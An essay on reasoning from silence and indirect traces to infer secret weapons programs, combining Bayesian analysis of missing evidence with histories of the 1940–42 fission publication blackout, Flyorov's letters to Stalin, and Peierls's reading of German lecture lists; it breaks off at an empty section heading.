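# Inferring secret weapons programs from absences and indirect traces

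## When silence counts as evidence

Governments that build weapons in secret try to hide the laboratories, factories and weapons, so outsiders usually see only side effects. Papers on a subject stop appearing, a well-known scientist stops attending conferences, or a chemical plant gets an order that its usual customers would never place. People have inferred secret programs from clues like these since at least 1942, when the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov wrote to Stalin that American papers on nuclear fission had vanished from the journals. Some of these inferences were right, and others were false alarms about programs that did not exist. There have also been misses, where nobody noticed a real program.

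Historians call part of this reasoning an argument from silence, which is an inference from not finding something that people would be expected to say, publish or show. Such arguments have a poor reputation. Duncan (2012), in *The Curious Silence of the Dog and Paul of Tarsus*, had trouble finding a favourable use of the phrase in any field, and admitted that this observation was itself an argument from silence.

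### Three inferences that are easy to confuse

Flyorov inferred a hidden program from a signal that had stopped. This kind of reasoning needs a baseline, meaning how much of the signal (papers per year, say) one would expect if nobody were hiding anything. Without a baseline, one cannot tell whether a weak or absent signal is unusual for the subject.

An inspector who searches a country, finds nothing and concludes that there is no program is also arguing from silence, but in the opposite direction. The absence of a trace that a program would have left is evidence against the program only if the search was good enough to have found the trace.

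A procurement trace is a purchase, order or shipment that points to the activity it supplies. Unlike an absence, it is something analysts have found, but it can be hard to interpret because other customers may want the same goods.

The most harmful mistake is to confuse silence that is weak evidence against a program with silence that is evidence for one. Suppose inspectors find no weapons, and an official answers that a clever enough program would leave no traces. That's a fair point, and it makes the empty search weaker evidence that there is no program. But the official needs a further reason to treat the empty search as a sign of a clever program. That inference would hold only if places with secret programs showed fewer traces than places without them.

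### The likelihood ratio

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which any of these clues should move an opinion. Write H for "a secret program exists" and S for silence in a field that used to publish. P(H|S) means the probability of H given S. In odds form the rule is:

P(H|S) / P(not-H|S) = [P(S|H) / P(S|not-H)] × [P(H) / P(not-H)]

The last bracket is the prior odds, meaning the odds an analyst gave that a secret program exists before considering the silence. The bracket before it is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if a program exists divided by the probability of the same evidence if none exists. Multiplying the two gives the new odds.

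Suppose an analyst initially gives a program a 10% chance of existing, or odds of 1 to 9, and judges the silence nine times as probable with a program as without one. The new odds are 9 to 9, so a clue that sounds strong raises the probability only to 50%.

The starting figure matters as much as the clue. Ideally it comes from a base rate, which is how common secret programs are among comparable countries or organisations. The same silence would raise a starting figure of 2% to only about 16%, but it would raise one of 30% to 79%. Two analysts who agree about everything in the journals can therefore reach very different conclusions if they start from different figures.

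There is a second constraint, which people break more often. Before looking, the analyst's estimate has to equal the average of the two estimates that looking could produce, weighted by how probable each outcome is:

P(H) = P(H|S)P(S) + P(H|not-S)P(not-S)

If silence would raise the probability of a program, continued publication must lower it, because the probability before checking is a weighted average of the probabilities after each result. So an analyst can't treat missing papers as evidence of secrecy and also treat continued publication as evidence of a cover story. If programs tend to keep publishing as cover, silence is not good evidence of one. Strevens (2008), in *Objective Evidence and Absence*, suggests the name "risk principle" for the rule that any test able to confirm a hypothesis must also be able to disconfirm it.

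The likelihood ratio for silence doesn't determine how far continued publication should lower the estimate. Silence can be strong evidence for a program even when continued publication is only weak evidence against one. If 90% of programs would silence their field and 10% of fields without a program fall silent anyway, the ratio is 9. Starting from the analyst's 10% estimate, silence raises it to 50% and continued publication lowers it to about 1%. If the figures are instead 45% and 5%, the ratio is still 9 and silence still raises the estimate to 50%, but continued publication lowers it only to about 6%.

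The same arithmetic applies to procurement traces. If nine in ten secret programs would have to buy a certain valve, and one in ten ordinary factories also buys it, an order for the valve has a likelihood ratio of 9. If only one in ten thousand ordinary factories buys it, the ratio is 9,000. The valve and the program are the same in both cases, so an analyst can't tell which case applies by studying only the program and needs to check the order records of ordinary industry.

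### Ten papers, then none

A field might average ten papers per half-year and then produce none in the next. The simplest model for such counts is the Poisson distribution, which describes events that happen independently at a steady average rate. If the average is ten, the chance of seeing none is e^-10, about 0.00005, or one in 22,000. So something changed, but we can't tell what from this probability alone.

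Even the conclusion that something changed depends on the baseline. If ten papers was an unusually high count and the true average is five per half-year, the chance of an empty half-year is about 0.7%. Papers also tend to come in batches. If two laboratories write nearly everything in the field, and the ten papers normally amount to two batches of five, the chance that no batch appears in a half-year is e^-2, or roughly 14%. A partial fall is weaker evidence than an empty half-year. Even if papers appear independently and the true average is ten, a half-year with four or fewer happens about 3% of the time when nothing is wrong.

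The figure 0.00005 is the probability of silence if nothing changed, and it is easy to mistake for the probability that there is no program. Silence can also have other causes that involve no program. A war may have closed the laboratories or sent their staff to the army. The researchers may have moved to other work because they had exhausted the subject or lost their funding. Or the papers may have come out as usual but the journals never reached the reader, as often happens in wartime.

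Each of these rivals adds to P(S|not-H) in proportion to how plausible it was beforehand and how likely it would make the silence. The following invented numbers show how a likelihood ratio of 9 might arise.

| What is happening | Probability before the silence | Chance of silence in that case | Probability after the silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons program under secrecy | 10% | 90% | 50% |
| No program; war disruption | 9% | 50% | 25% |
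| No program; researchers moved to other work | 4.5% | 60% | 15% |
| No program; journals not arriving | 4.5% | 40% | 10% |
| No program; nothing changed | 72% | 0.005% | under 0.1% |

The chance of silence is 10% when averaged over the four rows without a program and 90% with a program, so the ratio is 9. The hypothesis in the bottom row, which the Poisson calculation almost ruled out, began as by far the most probable and ends with almost no probability. Only part of the probability it lost went to the weapons program.

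The table also gives a reason to check whether papers on other subjects from the same country still arrive on time, which would take an afternoon in a library. If they do, missing journals can't explain the silence, and general war disruption becomes a much less likely explanation, since it would have had to affect one field but not neighbouring ones. Removing the journals row, cutting war disruption to a fifth of its weight, and leaving the other weights unchanged raises the probability of a program from 50% to 71%.

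What became of the authors is harder to interpret. If they now publish on an unrelated subject, the move to other work explains the silence. If they publish nothing anywhere, their disappearance can be treated as a separate clue only if it is independent of the missing papers, both when there is a program and when there isn't. In that case, a likelihood ratio of 9 for the disappearance would raise the estimate from 50% to 90%. But a general mobilisation would both stop the papers and remove the authors, so the clues may not be independent. The estimate should then be updated using the likelihood ratio for vanished authors given that the papers have already stopped, which may be much closer to 1.

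### Searching many fields

All of this assumes that the analyst was already watching the field that went quiet. Suppose instead that she searches 200 fields for anything odd, and that each has a 1% chance of a random gap. On average she will find two gaps that mean nothing, and the chance of finding at least one is 87%. Each will look as striking as a gap in a field she had picked in advance.

A small field can go half a year without a paper by chance. On the Poisson model, the probability is 1% for a field that averages 4.6 papers per half-year and 5% for one that averages three. Monitoring 200 fields of the smaller size would therefore produce about ten false alarms every half-year. Searching past records also adds false alarms. Ten years of records for 200 fields contain 4,000 half-years, and if each has a 1% chance of being empty, about 40 will be.

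If exactly one of the 200 fields hides a program, and that program is certain to stop the papers, the analyst finds about three silent fields, one of which hides the program. The likelihood ratio of a gap is 100 here, much higher than the 9 in the earlier example, but each gap still has only about a one-in-three chance of marking the program because the base rate was one in 200.

One remedy is to use an indicator, an observable sign chosen before the search because a secret program would probably produce it. The other is to require a more extreme gap. Limiting false alarms to an average of one per twenty searches of 200 fields means accepting only gaps with a probability of 0.00025 or less under the baseline. The fall from ten papers to none easily meets this threshold. But a stricter threshold protects only against gaps that arise by chance. A wide search will also pick up fields where research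 really did stop or the main journal closed, and these will pass the test every time.

### What historians ask of a silence

Historians faced this problem long before intelligence analysts wrote about it, usually when a chronicle failed to mention a battle. In 1966 the philosopher John Lange collected the conditions that handbooks of historical method placed on arguments from silence. According to Duncan, the conditions were that a surviving document does not mention the event, that its author meant to list every event of that kind, and that the author could not have overlooked this one. Lange thought that even then the argument was suggestive but never conclusive, and that someone who knew the material had to judge each case.

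Scientific journals fail only the demand for a complete list. A physics journal prints what authors submit and referees approve, not everything that a country's physicists are doing. A single missing paper therefore means little, and the argument has to rest on a rate. An abstracting service that tries to index every paper in a field is closer to what Lange had in mind, as is a satellite survey that photographs every large building in a region.

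In a 2014 article, Timothy McGrew expressed the conditions as probabilities. The method, as Milstead describes it in *Religion and Arguments from Silence*, consists of three questions. If the event happened, how probable is it that the author noticed it? If the author noticed it, how probable is it that the author recorded it? If the author recorded it, how probable is it that the record survived and that historians know of it? Multiplying the three probabilities gives the approximate chance that we would have the evidence if the event had happened.

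An analyst who wants to conclude from silence that a country has no weapons program can ask three questions: would a program have left a trace, would anyone have seen it, and would the report have reached the analyst? Multiplying the probabilities of the three gives the chance that the analyst would have heard of a program, and this product shrinks quickly as the probabilities fall. Suppose the analyst starts from even odds and silence is nearly certain if there is no program. If each probability is 0.9, the product is 0.73, and silence raises the probability that there is no program from 50% to 79%. If each is 0.67, the product is 0.30, and the probability that there is no program stays below 60%.

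An argument from silence is weaker when it relies on a second-hand source. In a Victorian example that Milstead analyzes, Walter Cassels argued that the early bishop Papias did not know the Gospels of Luke and John, because the later historian Eusebius never says that Papias mentions them. Six probabilities have to be high for this argument to work, instead of three. If each is 0.95, the argument is about as good as McGrew's first example, but if each is 0.6, it barely moves the probability from 50%. Inferences from intelligence summaries often have this structure. A minister who concludes that a program doesn't exist because a summary doesn't mention it is assuming that the sources would have reported the program and that the summary would have included their reports, and each step in that inference needs its own probability.

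These questions test a condition that philosophers describe more generally as "epistemic coverage". *The epistemology of absence-based inference* takes the notion from Sanford Goldberg. A person has coverage of a subject when, for a high proportion of the claims in it, her sources give her evidence of a claim if and only if it is true. Someone with good coverage of a town's news can conclude from hearing no report of a fire that the town hall did not burn down. Outsiders rarely have such coverage of a state's weapons laboratories, because secrecy is meant to limit it.

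It also matters who is silent and why. A chronicler may not have heard of the battle, but an editor who withholds a paper knows what is in it. Madsen and Yousefi, two psychologists at the London School of Economics, model silence with a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities, in which a source's failure to speak often reflects conflicting motives. This suits a stopped signal better than the older conditions from Lange and McGrew, who ask whether the author would have spoken if the thing were true. For missing fission papers, the questions are whether researchers would have stopped publishing if there were a secret weapons program, and whether anything else would have made them stop.

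### "Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence"

In June 2002, US Secretary of Defense Donald Rumsfeld answered a question about Iraqi weapons by saying that "the absence of evidence is not the evidence of absence". Some months later, an American intelligence estimate wrongly concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program. In *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, Stephens (2011) uses Rumsfeld's remark as his main example and argues that it is false whenever three conditions hold.

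The first condition is uncertainty, which means that nobody is already sure the weapons exist. The second is genuine evidence, which requires that the thing one is looking for be more probable if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Not finding it is then more probable if the hypothesis is false, and so lowers the probability of the hypothesis. The third is that the reasoner must take account of everything known. In Stephens's example of a cabin in the snow, a lack of bear tracks is normally evidence that no bear came by. But if a friend in the cabin likes to cover up bear tracks, there will be none whether or not a bear came, so their absence is not evidence.

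The best argument for Rumsfeld's position is that a state may hide its weapons, but this gives him only limited support. An empty search would be no evidence either way if concealment were perfect, and it is some evidence that the weapons don't exist if concealment sometimes fails. Finding nothing doesn't support the claim that they exist in either case.

Stephens adds that absence counts as evidence only if someone has searched. Someone who never looked for tracks would see none whether or not a bear had passed. He acknowledges that his result shows only that absence should lower one's confidence, not by how much, and that other evidence may outweigh it. He also grants that the motto is true if it means only that absence doesn't logically prove anything.

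Most of the disagreement is over how much evidence an absence provides. Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, argued that textbook examples of this fallacy are weak inductive arguments, not unsound ones. In a 2009 paper on fossils, Elliott Sober reached a similar view of the motto that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. Suppose an expedition looks for the remains of a species intermediate between two others and finds none. Sober argues that this is some evidence that the two have no common ancestor, but typically very little, because fossils are rare and expeditions miss most of them. On this reading, the motto is literally false but roughly right in practice.

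Suppose that weapons inspectors never report a program where there is none, and that the estimated probability of a program is 50% before they search. If their search has a 10% chance of finding a real program, finding nothing lowers the estimate to 47%. If the chance is 80%, the estimate falls to 17%, and if it is 99%, to 1%. The motto "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is therefore nearly right for the first search but very wrong for the last.

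Strevens, in a reply to Sober, doubts that anyone can know which kind of search they have made. Nearly everyone agrees that if a creature never existed, the chance of finding no fossil of it is about 1. If it did exist, the chance of finding none depends on where it lived, how it died, what happened to the rocks afterwards and where the expedition dug. Scientists will assign different probabilities to these, so they will disagree about how strongly an empty search counts against the creature's existence, even though they agree that it does count against it. They can't tell whether to conclude that the creature never existed or that they haven't looked hard enough. Finding a fossil avoids this problem, because there is no chance of finding one if the creature never lived. Strevens therefore proposes reading the motto as the claim that absence of evidence is typically not *objective* evidence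 of absence.

For secret programs, this objection seems stronger than Sober's, because the chance of silence given a program depends on how a foreign government thinks about secrecy, which is what outsiders know least about. Duncan makes a blunter version of the complaint against Stephens. He argues that Bayes' theorem can't produce numbers unless someone puts numbers in, and in most historical cases nobody has them. He concludes that an argument from silence rests largely on the authority of the expert who makes it. His example is the dog in the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", which did not bark on the night that a racehorse disappeared. Holmes infers that the dog knew the thief. Because the inference comes from Holmes, nobody in the story objects that the dog might have been asleep, drugged or busy eating, or that the witnesses might have missed the bark or lied about it.

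That accurately describes how such arguments persuade people, but it's a poor reason to abandon the numbers. Milstead suggests working with a range, from the strongest reasonable probabilities to the weakest. In the example of the ten papers, an analyst who isn't sure of the ratio of 9 might try 3 and 30 instead, and get 25% and 77%. That range is wide, but it is more useful to a decision-maker than an expert's assurance that the silence is significant. It also shows the expert which assumption to check.

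A more recent paper, *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?* (2025), defends arguing from absence even when the missing evidence was unlikely to be found. It starts from geologists who study the distant past and argue from missing evidence, although so few traces survive that they can't expect to find any particular one. Its defence of them, the Pragmatic View, is that treating an absence as meaningful gives researchers a framework for investigating the assumptions behind it, such as whether the rocks would have lasted. But researchers can investigate a hypothesis without believing it, so the practice may not need this much defending. The difference between investigating and believing matters in intelligence work, because the probability that justifies sending someone to look is much lower than the one that justifies a bombing raid or a crash program of one's own. Holmes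 used the dog's silence as a reason to investigate. As Duncan points out, it gave him a suspect, and he then found the evidence that confirmed his suspicion.

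## The fission papers that stopped appearing, 1940–1942

In December 1938 the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that neutrons can split uranium, a process soon called fission, and laboratories across Europe and America took up the subject. A year later the Princeton physicist Louis Turner had enough material for a long review (1940). JF Ptak Science Books' *Turner's Bibliographic Review of Nuclear Fission, 1934-1940* (2013) reprints his list of 133 references. Nearly a hundred of the papers he cited had come out in the twelve months after the discovery. So many papers in one year made a later silence easier to notice.

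Physicists were open about fission in 1939 even though they knew it might lead to a bomb. In *Nuclear Fission*, Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986) studied reactions to the discovery that year and concluded that the possibility of a bomb was common knowledge. Most nuclear physicists thought a bomb too distant to worry about and assumed that if anyone built one, it would be the next generation.

### Szilard's appeal and Joliot's refusal

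Leo Szilard disagreed. He was a Hungarian refugee working with physicists at Columbia University, and since 1933 he had been thinking about chain reactions, in which each nucleus that breaks up releases particles that break up others. In 1935 he had suggested to an Oxford professor that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share their dangerous results only with each other. The historian Spencer Weart used the physicists' private papers to reconstruct what happened when Szilard tried to apply this idea to fission, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976).

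On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led the French work in Paris, warning that if fission released more than one neutron, extremely dangerous bombs might follow. He promised to cable if the Americans agreed to withhold results. Two days later Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia, also wrote to Joliot but didn't mention secrecy. Fermi's first response to Szilard's idea had been "Nuts!" No cable came, and in March Joliot's group published its finding that fission does release neutrons.

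The Columbia physicists had found the same thing. They sent their papers to *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard then persuaded Fermi to ask the journal to delay them. At the end of the month, Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf telegraphed Paris to propose a wider arrangement. Physicists would keep sending papers to journals to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them, and manuscripts would circulate privately among laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark. Two prominent British physicists promised support, and Niels Bohr agreed despite his doubts.

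Joliot refused, writing in his last cable, "my opinion is to publish now". He disliked secrecy on principle and doubted that every laboratory would keep to a pact promoted, as far as he knew, by two refugees. Being first would also help him raise money for nuclear power, which he thought was much closer than a bomb. His group also believed, because of a mistaken American press release, that the key result was already out.

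On 22 April 1939, *Nature* printed the French estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). The paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. George Thomson decided to warn the British government. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office. The paper's publication thus led to the first official uranium research in both countries.

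### Breit's committee

When war began in September 1939, physicists in France, Germany and Britain began to withhold work of military interest. Americans, still neutral, went on publishing, apart from a few papers that Szilard managed to stop. In February 1940 he held back one of his own, in which he calculated that a nuclear reactor would probably work. In April he persuaded Fermi's student Herbert Anderson to withhold a thesis that was already in proof. A reactor needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing them, and Fermi and Anderson had found that carbon absorbs very few. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard suggested keeping this measurement secret, but George Pegram, a senior colleague at Columbia, eventually asked him to do so.

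In late May Turner sent Szilard a paper and asked whether he should withhold it. In it he predicted that ordinary uranium that captured neutrons in a reactor would turn in steps into a new element, now called plutonium, that would also undergo fission. Turner agreed to wait, but the 15 June *Physical Review* carried a letter by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson of Berkeley that reported the first of these steps, the making of element 93. According to Weart, they had not seen its connection to fission. Physicists from as far away as Britain protested that the letter revealed too much.

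By then Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had talked at length with Szilard and had proposed at the National Research Council that someone should control what American journals published on fission. The Council set up a committee covering every field of possible military interest, with Breit in charge of uranium. In the 1975 interview *Gregory Breit*, he told Weart that he had described his subcommittee as dealing with isotopes because he didn't want to mention uranium.

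According to the official American history, Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (1945), an editor who doubted whether a paper should appear sent a copy to Breit, who usually circulated it to the other members and told the editor their decision. The scheme was voluntary throughout, and Weart stresses that the government had no part in it. Breit told the editors that he expected to publish the papers eventually, with their original dates.

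In March 1946 Tate, still the editor of *Physical Review*, listed 18 withheld letters and articles that he was about to release, according to APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024). Two of them reported the discovery of plutonium. Glenn Seaborg and his colleagues had submitted them in January and March 1941, and they appeared in April 1946.

### How much went missing, and when

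Counts of fission papers don't support the usual story that they vanished from American journals in the summer of 1940. The physicist William Stephens published a list of these papers in 1948, which is available in JF Ptak Science Books' *Partial Bibliography on Nuclear Fission and Transuranic Elements* (2015). The list is incomplete, so the counts are approximate, but the pattern is clear.

| Year | Papers in *Physical Review* | Papers in German and Austrian journals |
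|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 35 | 9 |
| 1941 | 25 | 8 |
| 1942 | 0 | 9 |
| 1943 | 0 | 14 |

*Physical Review* came out in two volumes a year, so its entries can also be split by half-year. There are 17 for the first half of 1940, 18 for the second, 17 for the first half of 1941, 8 for the second, and then none for two years. Breit's committee started work around the middle of 1940, but the number of fission papers hardly changed for a full year afterwards.

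The committee seems to have let through whatever it considered harmless, and most of what physicists do with a new phenomenon is harmless. They measure how far the fragments travel, or identify another radioactive isotope of iodine. Some of the papers from the summer of 1940 were probably also on their way to the printer already, but that can't explain the ones from the spring of 1941. Between July 1940 and December 1941 the journal printed 43 of the papers on the 1948 list, compared with the 18 on Tate's list of withheld work. Fermi's name is on two of the 43. One is about the proportions in which fission yields its products and the other is about splitting uranium with alpha particles. A reader could not have learned from either that he was trying to build a reactor.

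Someone who only counted papers would therefore have noticed nothing before the second half of 1941, but a close reader might have noticed by the end of 1940 that particular results were overdue. McMillan and Abelson had made element 93 and found that it was radioactive, so the obvious next question was what it decayed into. Nobody in America published an answer. Nobody there published a figure for how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons either, though every group that hoped to build a reactor needed one.

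The drop in late 1941 seems to have had a different cause. Smyth wrote that most American physicists had by then gone into some kind of war work, and that the committee soon received almost no papers as a result. At least three of the last eight papers came from Rome, Copenhagen and Stockholm, where physicists were not doing American war work.

American fission research disappeared from the journals in two stages. The results that mattered for a bomb had stopped appearing by the summer of 1940, nearly two years before Flyorov wrote to Stalin about the missing papers. The rest disappeared only a few months before he checked the journals.

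### What Flyorov was looking for

Georgy Flyorov had a personal reason to read American journals. In 1940, working under Igor Kurchatov in Leningrad, he and Konstantin Petrzhak were measuring fission in uranium with an ionisation chamber, which registers the fragments electrically. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*, the chamber kept registering fission after they removed the neutron source. The uranium was splitting by itself, and they announced this spontaneous fission in a short letter that *Physical Review* printed that July. They then waited for other physicists to respond.

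The account of what Flyorov did next comes mostly from his own recollections, which the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research at Dubna collects in *Учёные ОИЯИ в Великой Отечественной войне*, a lecture on its scientists in the Second World War. After the German invasion in June 1941, Kurchatov left nuclear physics to work on protecting ships from mines. Flyorov volunteered for the militia and ended up on an air force engineering course in Yoshkar-Ola, where he got permission to work on chain-reaction calculations in a freezing reading room. He thought then that if anyone could build an atomic bomb, it would be the Germans, not the Americans, British or French.

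In December 1941 he talked his way to Kazan, where the Academy of Sciences had moved, and argued for a bomb before a group that included the physicists Abram Ioffe and Pyotr Kapitsa. They told him it was a serious matter but would take far too many people and too much money in wartime. He also looked through the English-language journals in a library there and found no mention of spontaneous fission, though he had little time to search.

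Early in 1942, Georgy Flyorov's squadron was based at Voronezh, where the university had left behind its library, including American physics journals. He searched the latest issues for reactions to his own discovery and for new work on fission, and found neither. The lack of fission papers from Britain and France was perhaps to be expected of countries at war, but there were none from the United States either. He concluded that publication in the field had been stopped and, in his words, "sounded the alarm".

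These recollections fit the counts fairly well. The last American entry for 1941 on the 1948 list is in an early autumn issue, so someone reading the newest issues in Voronezh that winter would have found almost nothing, compared with a paper every week or two a year earlier.

### What he wrote

Flyorov wrote to Kurchatov, the Academy, the State Defence Committee and, in April 1942, Stalin. His letter to Kurchatov included pages of calculations and a sketch of a bomb that would fire one piece of uranium into another. He argued to Sergei Kaftanov, who dealt with science for the State Defence Committee, that the first state to build a nuclear bomb would be able to dictate its terms to the world. In his letter to Stalin, he proposed a meeting on nuclear research and warned that once the West had a bomb "there will be no time to decide who was guilty" of abandoning the work in the Soviet Union.

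The lines people quote from these letters are mostly about the stakes. The main evidence for the argument from silence is Flyorov's later recollection, and the documentary record is poor. JINR reports that the originals of his letters to Stalin are lost, although a draft of the April letter survives. In 1988 he reconstructed that letter from memory and said he had written it in Yoshkar-Ola, which is hard to reconcile with a letter prompted by a visit to a library in Voronezh.

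He had also sent Stalin an earlier letter, in November 1941, before he had seen either library, but it had no effect. So the missing papers can't be what first convinced him that the Soviet Union should restart its uranium work. His own calculations and his fear of Germany had already convinced him. The journals gave him the evidence he had lacked about what other countries were doing.

### Was it a good inference?

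The reasoning had two steps. The first went from missing papers to deliberate secrecy, and the second from secrecy to a bomb.

Much of Flyorov's first step was sound. He went to the library to check one subject, rather than searching dozens for something odd. The baseline was about 17 papers per half-year, so chance can't explain a half-year with none. He had the journals in hand, which rules out failed deliveries. Physicists rarely all drop a fashionable subject at once, and they were unlikely to drop this one while its biggest question, whether a chain reaction was possible, was still unanswered in print.

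The war was the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. American physicists had been leaving their laboratories for months before the United States entered the war in December 1941, many of them to work on radar. To Flyorov, in Voronezh, it must have seemed that they had no reason to stop ordinary research. By November 1941 the Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the centre of the radar work, had an approved budget of several million dollars, while all sixteen uranium projects together came to about $300,000. If Smyth is right about the papers, much of the silence Flyorov saw would have happened without any censorship of fission. He could have tested for this by checking whether other branches of nuclear physics were also publishing fewer papers, but his recollections don't mention such a check.

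The lack of response to Flyorov's own discovery was weaker evidence than it must have felt. A single letter from Leningrad may get no reply for many reasons, including that the effect is tiny and hard to measure. There was some interest in the subject, though, since the American chemist Willard Libby had published a paper in 1939 on whether uranium could split naturally. The first follow-up papers from outside the Soviet Union on the 1948 list were German, from 1943. By Flyorov's logic, that should have counted as a sign that Germany had no program to hide.

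The inference could most easily have failed at its second step. The physicists censored themselves through Breit's committee because they feared what Germany might do with their results, not to protect an American bomb program. In June 1940 that program hardly existed. The Army and Navy had transferred $6,000 for materials. The first real contract, for $40,000, began that November, and the decision to expand the work on a large scale came only in December 1941.

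A reader in Leningrad who noticed the missing results in the autumn of 1940 and told Stalin that the Americans were building a bomb would have raised a false alarm. Flyorov used much the same evidence in April 1942 and was right. The main difference was a decision made in Washington a few months earlier, which he knew nothing about. The likelihood ratio for the early silence was close to one, because frightened physicists without a program would have produced it about as reliably as a program would.

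Still, at either date the silence was good evidence for a more modest conclusion, that physicists who hide results on fission must think a bomb is possible enough to be worth the trouble. Flyorov could reasonably tell his government that, and it was enough to justify restarting research, as he was asking, but not to justify an industrial project.

### Did the letter matter?

In the popular version, one lieutenant, Georgy Flyorov, notices that fission papers have stopped appearing, writes to Stalin and starts the Soviet bomb program. Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров* gives roughly this account, though it adds that intelligence had confirmed the Western work by the time the army released him in 1943.

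The intelligence had come first. According to Högselius and Klüppelberg, in *Bomb geographies*, Soviet sources reported shortly after the German invasion of June 1941 that Britain and the United States were making massive efforts to develop a fission weapon. "Massive" overstates the American effort that summer. Moscow had previously assumed that nobody could build such a weapon in the foreseeable future. On their account, these reports made the Kremlin take an interest in its own nuclear physicists, and Kurchatov was chosen to lead the work.

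Flyorov's letter to Stalin came early enough to have helped. He wrote it five months before the State Defence Committee's order of 28 September 1942 on organising uranium work, which Gudin (2024) cites in *Сотрудники Института физики металлов Уральского отделения Российской академии наук*. Nobody knows whether Stalin read the letter. The letter to Kaftanov is more likely to have had an effect, because Kaftanov confirmed receiving it, and that September he and Ioffe sent the Committee a proposal to resume the work. But this sequence is only weak evidence of influence, because a stronger cause was already at work.

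An official who believed an intelligence report of a foreign project would have learned little from the missing papers, since such a project would already explain the silence in the journals. The silence would have been more useful to an official who suspected that the British had planted the report. Fabricating a document is easy, but keeping fission papers out of *Physical Review* would have taken the cooperation of most of the physicists in America. Flyorov's observation was therefore potentially most valuable as a check on the spies, though it is unclear whether anyone in Moscow used it that way.

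### Who else noticed

Other Soviet physicists besides Flyorov pressed for a bomb, but they argued from what they could read. In February 1941 V. A. Maslov wrote to the defence commissar, Semyon Timoshenko, to urge military work on uranium. He based his case on "numerous recent research papers", most of them from abroad (Maslov, 1941, *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*). As the counts would suggest, foreign papers were still arriving in quantity eight months after Breit began to censor them, and Maslov drew on them to argue that a chain reaction would work.

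One recollection suggests that the silence impressed others besides Flyorov. Igor Golovin, who worked with Kurchatov, later said that the complete lack of American response to the discovery of spontaneous fission helped convince the Soviets that the Americans were developing a bomb. The remark is known here only indirectly, from a book by the American physicist Herbert York quoted by JF Ptak Science Books, and Golovin made it after the American bomb was public knowledge. He may also have been repeating Flyorov's own story, as retold by colleagues.

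German physicists had at least as good a chance to notice that the papers had stopped. They had either read McMillan and Abelson or reached the same point independently, since Kurt Starke, and Strassmann with Hahn, published papers on element 93 in 1942. They too could have wondered why nothing more came from Berkeley. Weart follows the German work closely enough to describe its measurements on carbon, but doesn't mention a German who drew Flyorov's conclusion. This is weak evidence that no German did, because his subject was the Americans.

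In Germany, Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen measured carbon and reported in January 1941 that it absorbed too many neutrons to be useful. The result was wrong, and Fermi's unpublished figure would have contradicted it. The Germans gave up on carbon and turned to deuterium, the heavy form of hydrogen, but never got enough of it. They thought they had already answered the question about carbon, so they had no reason to wonder why the Americans had published nothing about it.

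## German physicists who stayed at their posts, 1941–1945

Flyorov inferred an American program from papers that had stopped appearing. Earlier in the war, Rudolf Peierls, a physicist in Birmingham, had begun reading German journals for signs of a German program. So much in them looked normal that he concluded Germany had no large program.

Peierls knew both the subject and the people. He had studied at Leipzig in the late 1920s under Werner Heisenberg, who by the war was the most famous physicist still in Germany. In 1940 Peierls and Otto Frisch wrote a memorandum for the British authorities estimating how much uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that splits most readily, a bomb would need.

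### Reading the lecture lists

Peierls described his method in an interview published by the American Institute of Physics. The interviewer was probably the historian Mark Walker, who asked him about the German program in the institute's *Oral history interview with Rudolf Ernst Peierls* (1985).

British intelligence officers asked Rudolf Peierls, through an intermediary, how they might find out what Germany was doing about uranium. He suggested checking whether the physicists who would probably be involved were away from their universities or had many visitors, and wrote a list of names that began with Heisenberg. The officers replied that Heisenberg was a peculiar choice, because he had lectured in Cambridge in 1939 and they had no record that he had ever left the country. Peierls was horrified that anyone would rely on such a poor record. British scientific intelligence later improved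 under a better chief, but Peierls decided to do some of his own, using what the Germans published.

Peierls's main source was the journal *Physikalische Zeitschrift*, which printed each semester's physics lectures at every German university. The lists showed nearly all the physicists in their normal places, lecturing on their normal subjects. Peierls trusted them because announcing a lecturer who wasn't there would have attracted attention locally. A university might have explained away one missing professor, but hiding a crash program this way would have required false entries at many universities, semester after semester, when students could see that nobody was teaching the courses.

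Heisenberg was an exception, since he wasn't lecturing. In a published paper, evidently from a thesis, a Leipzig student had also thanked Friedrich Hund for his help but not Heisenberg, although Peierls knew that the subject would have interested Heisenberg. Heisenberg then gave a very formal lecture, in Vienna as Peierls remembered it, that contained nothing new. Peierls concluded that Heisenberg "was up to something". The first two clues amount to one, because a professor who is away or too busy neither lectures nor helps students. Peierls also couldn't tell from them what was keeping Heisenberg busy.

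Peierls also looked for names in *Physikalische Berichte*, which printed summaries of physics papers. He noted who was summarising work on nuclear physics and on isotope separation, the process needed to extract uranium-235, and one of them was Karl Wirtz. He admitted he didn't find everyone this way, but his main impression was that there was "some mild work going on, but no crash program".

He repeated the story about the lecture lists in The New York Review of Books in 1993. He gave both accounts long after he knew the right answer, and neither includes a count of missing lecturers. But the method does date from the war. According to *The Principal Uncertainty*, Houghton's 2013 dissertation on American atomic intelligence, the British committee that studied the bomb from April 1940 obtained German periodicals through neutral countries and searched the course offerings of German universities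 for classes by the leading atomic physicists.

### What full lecture lists could rule out

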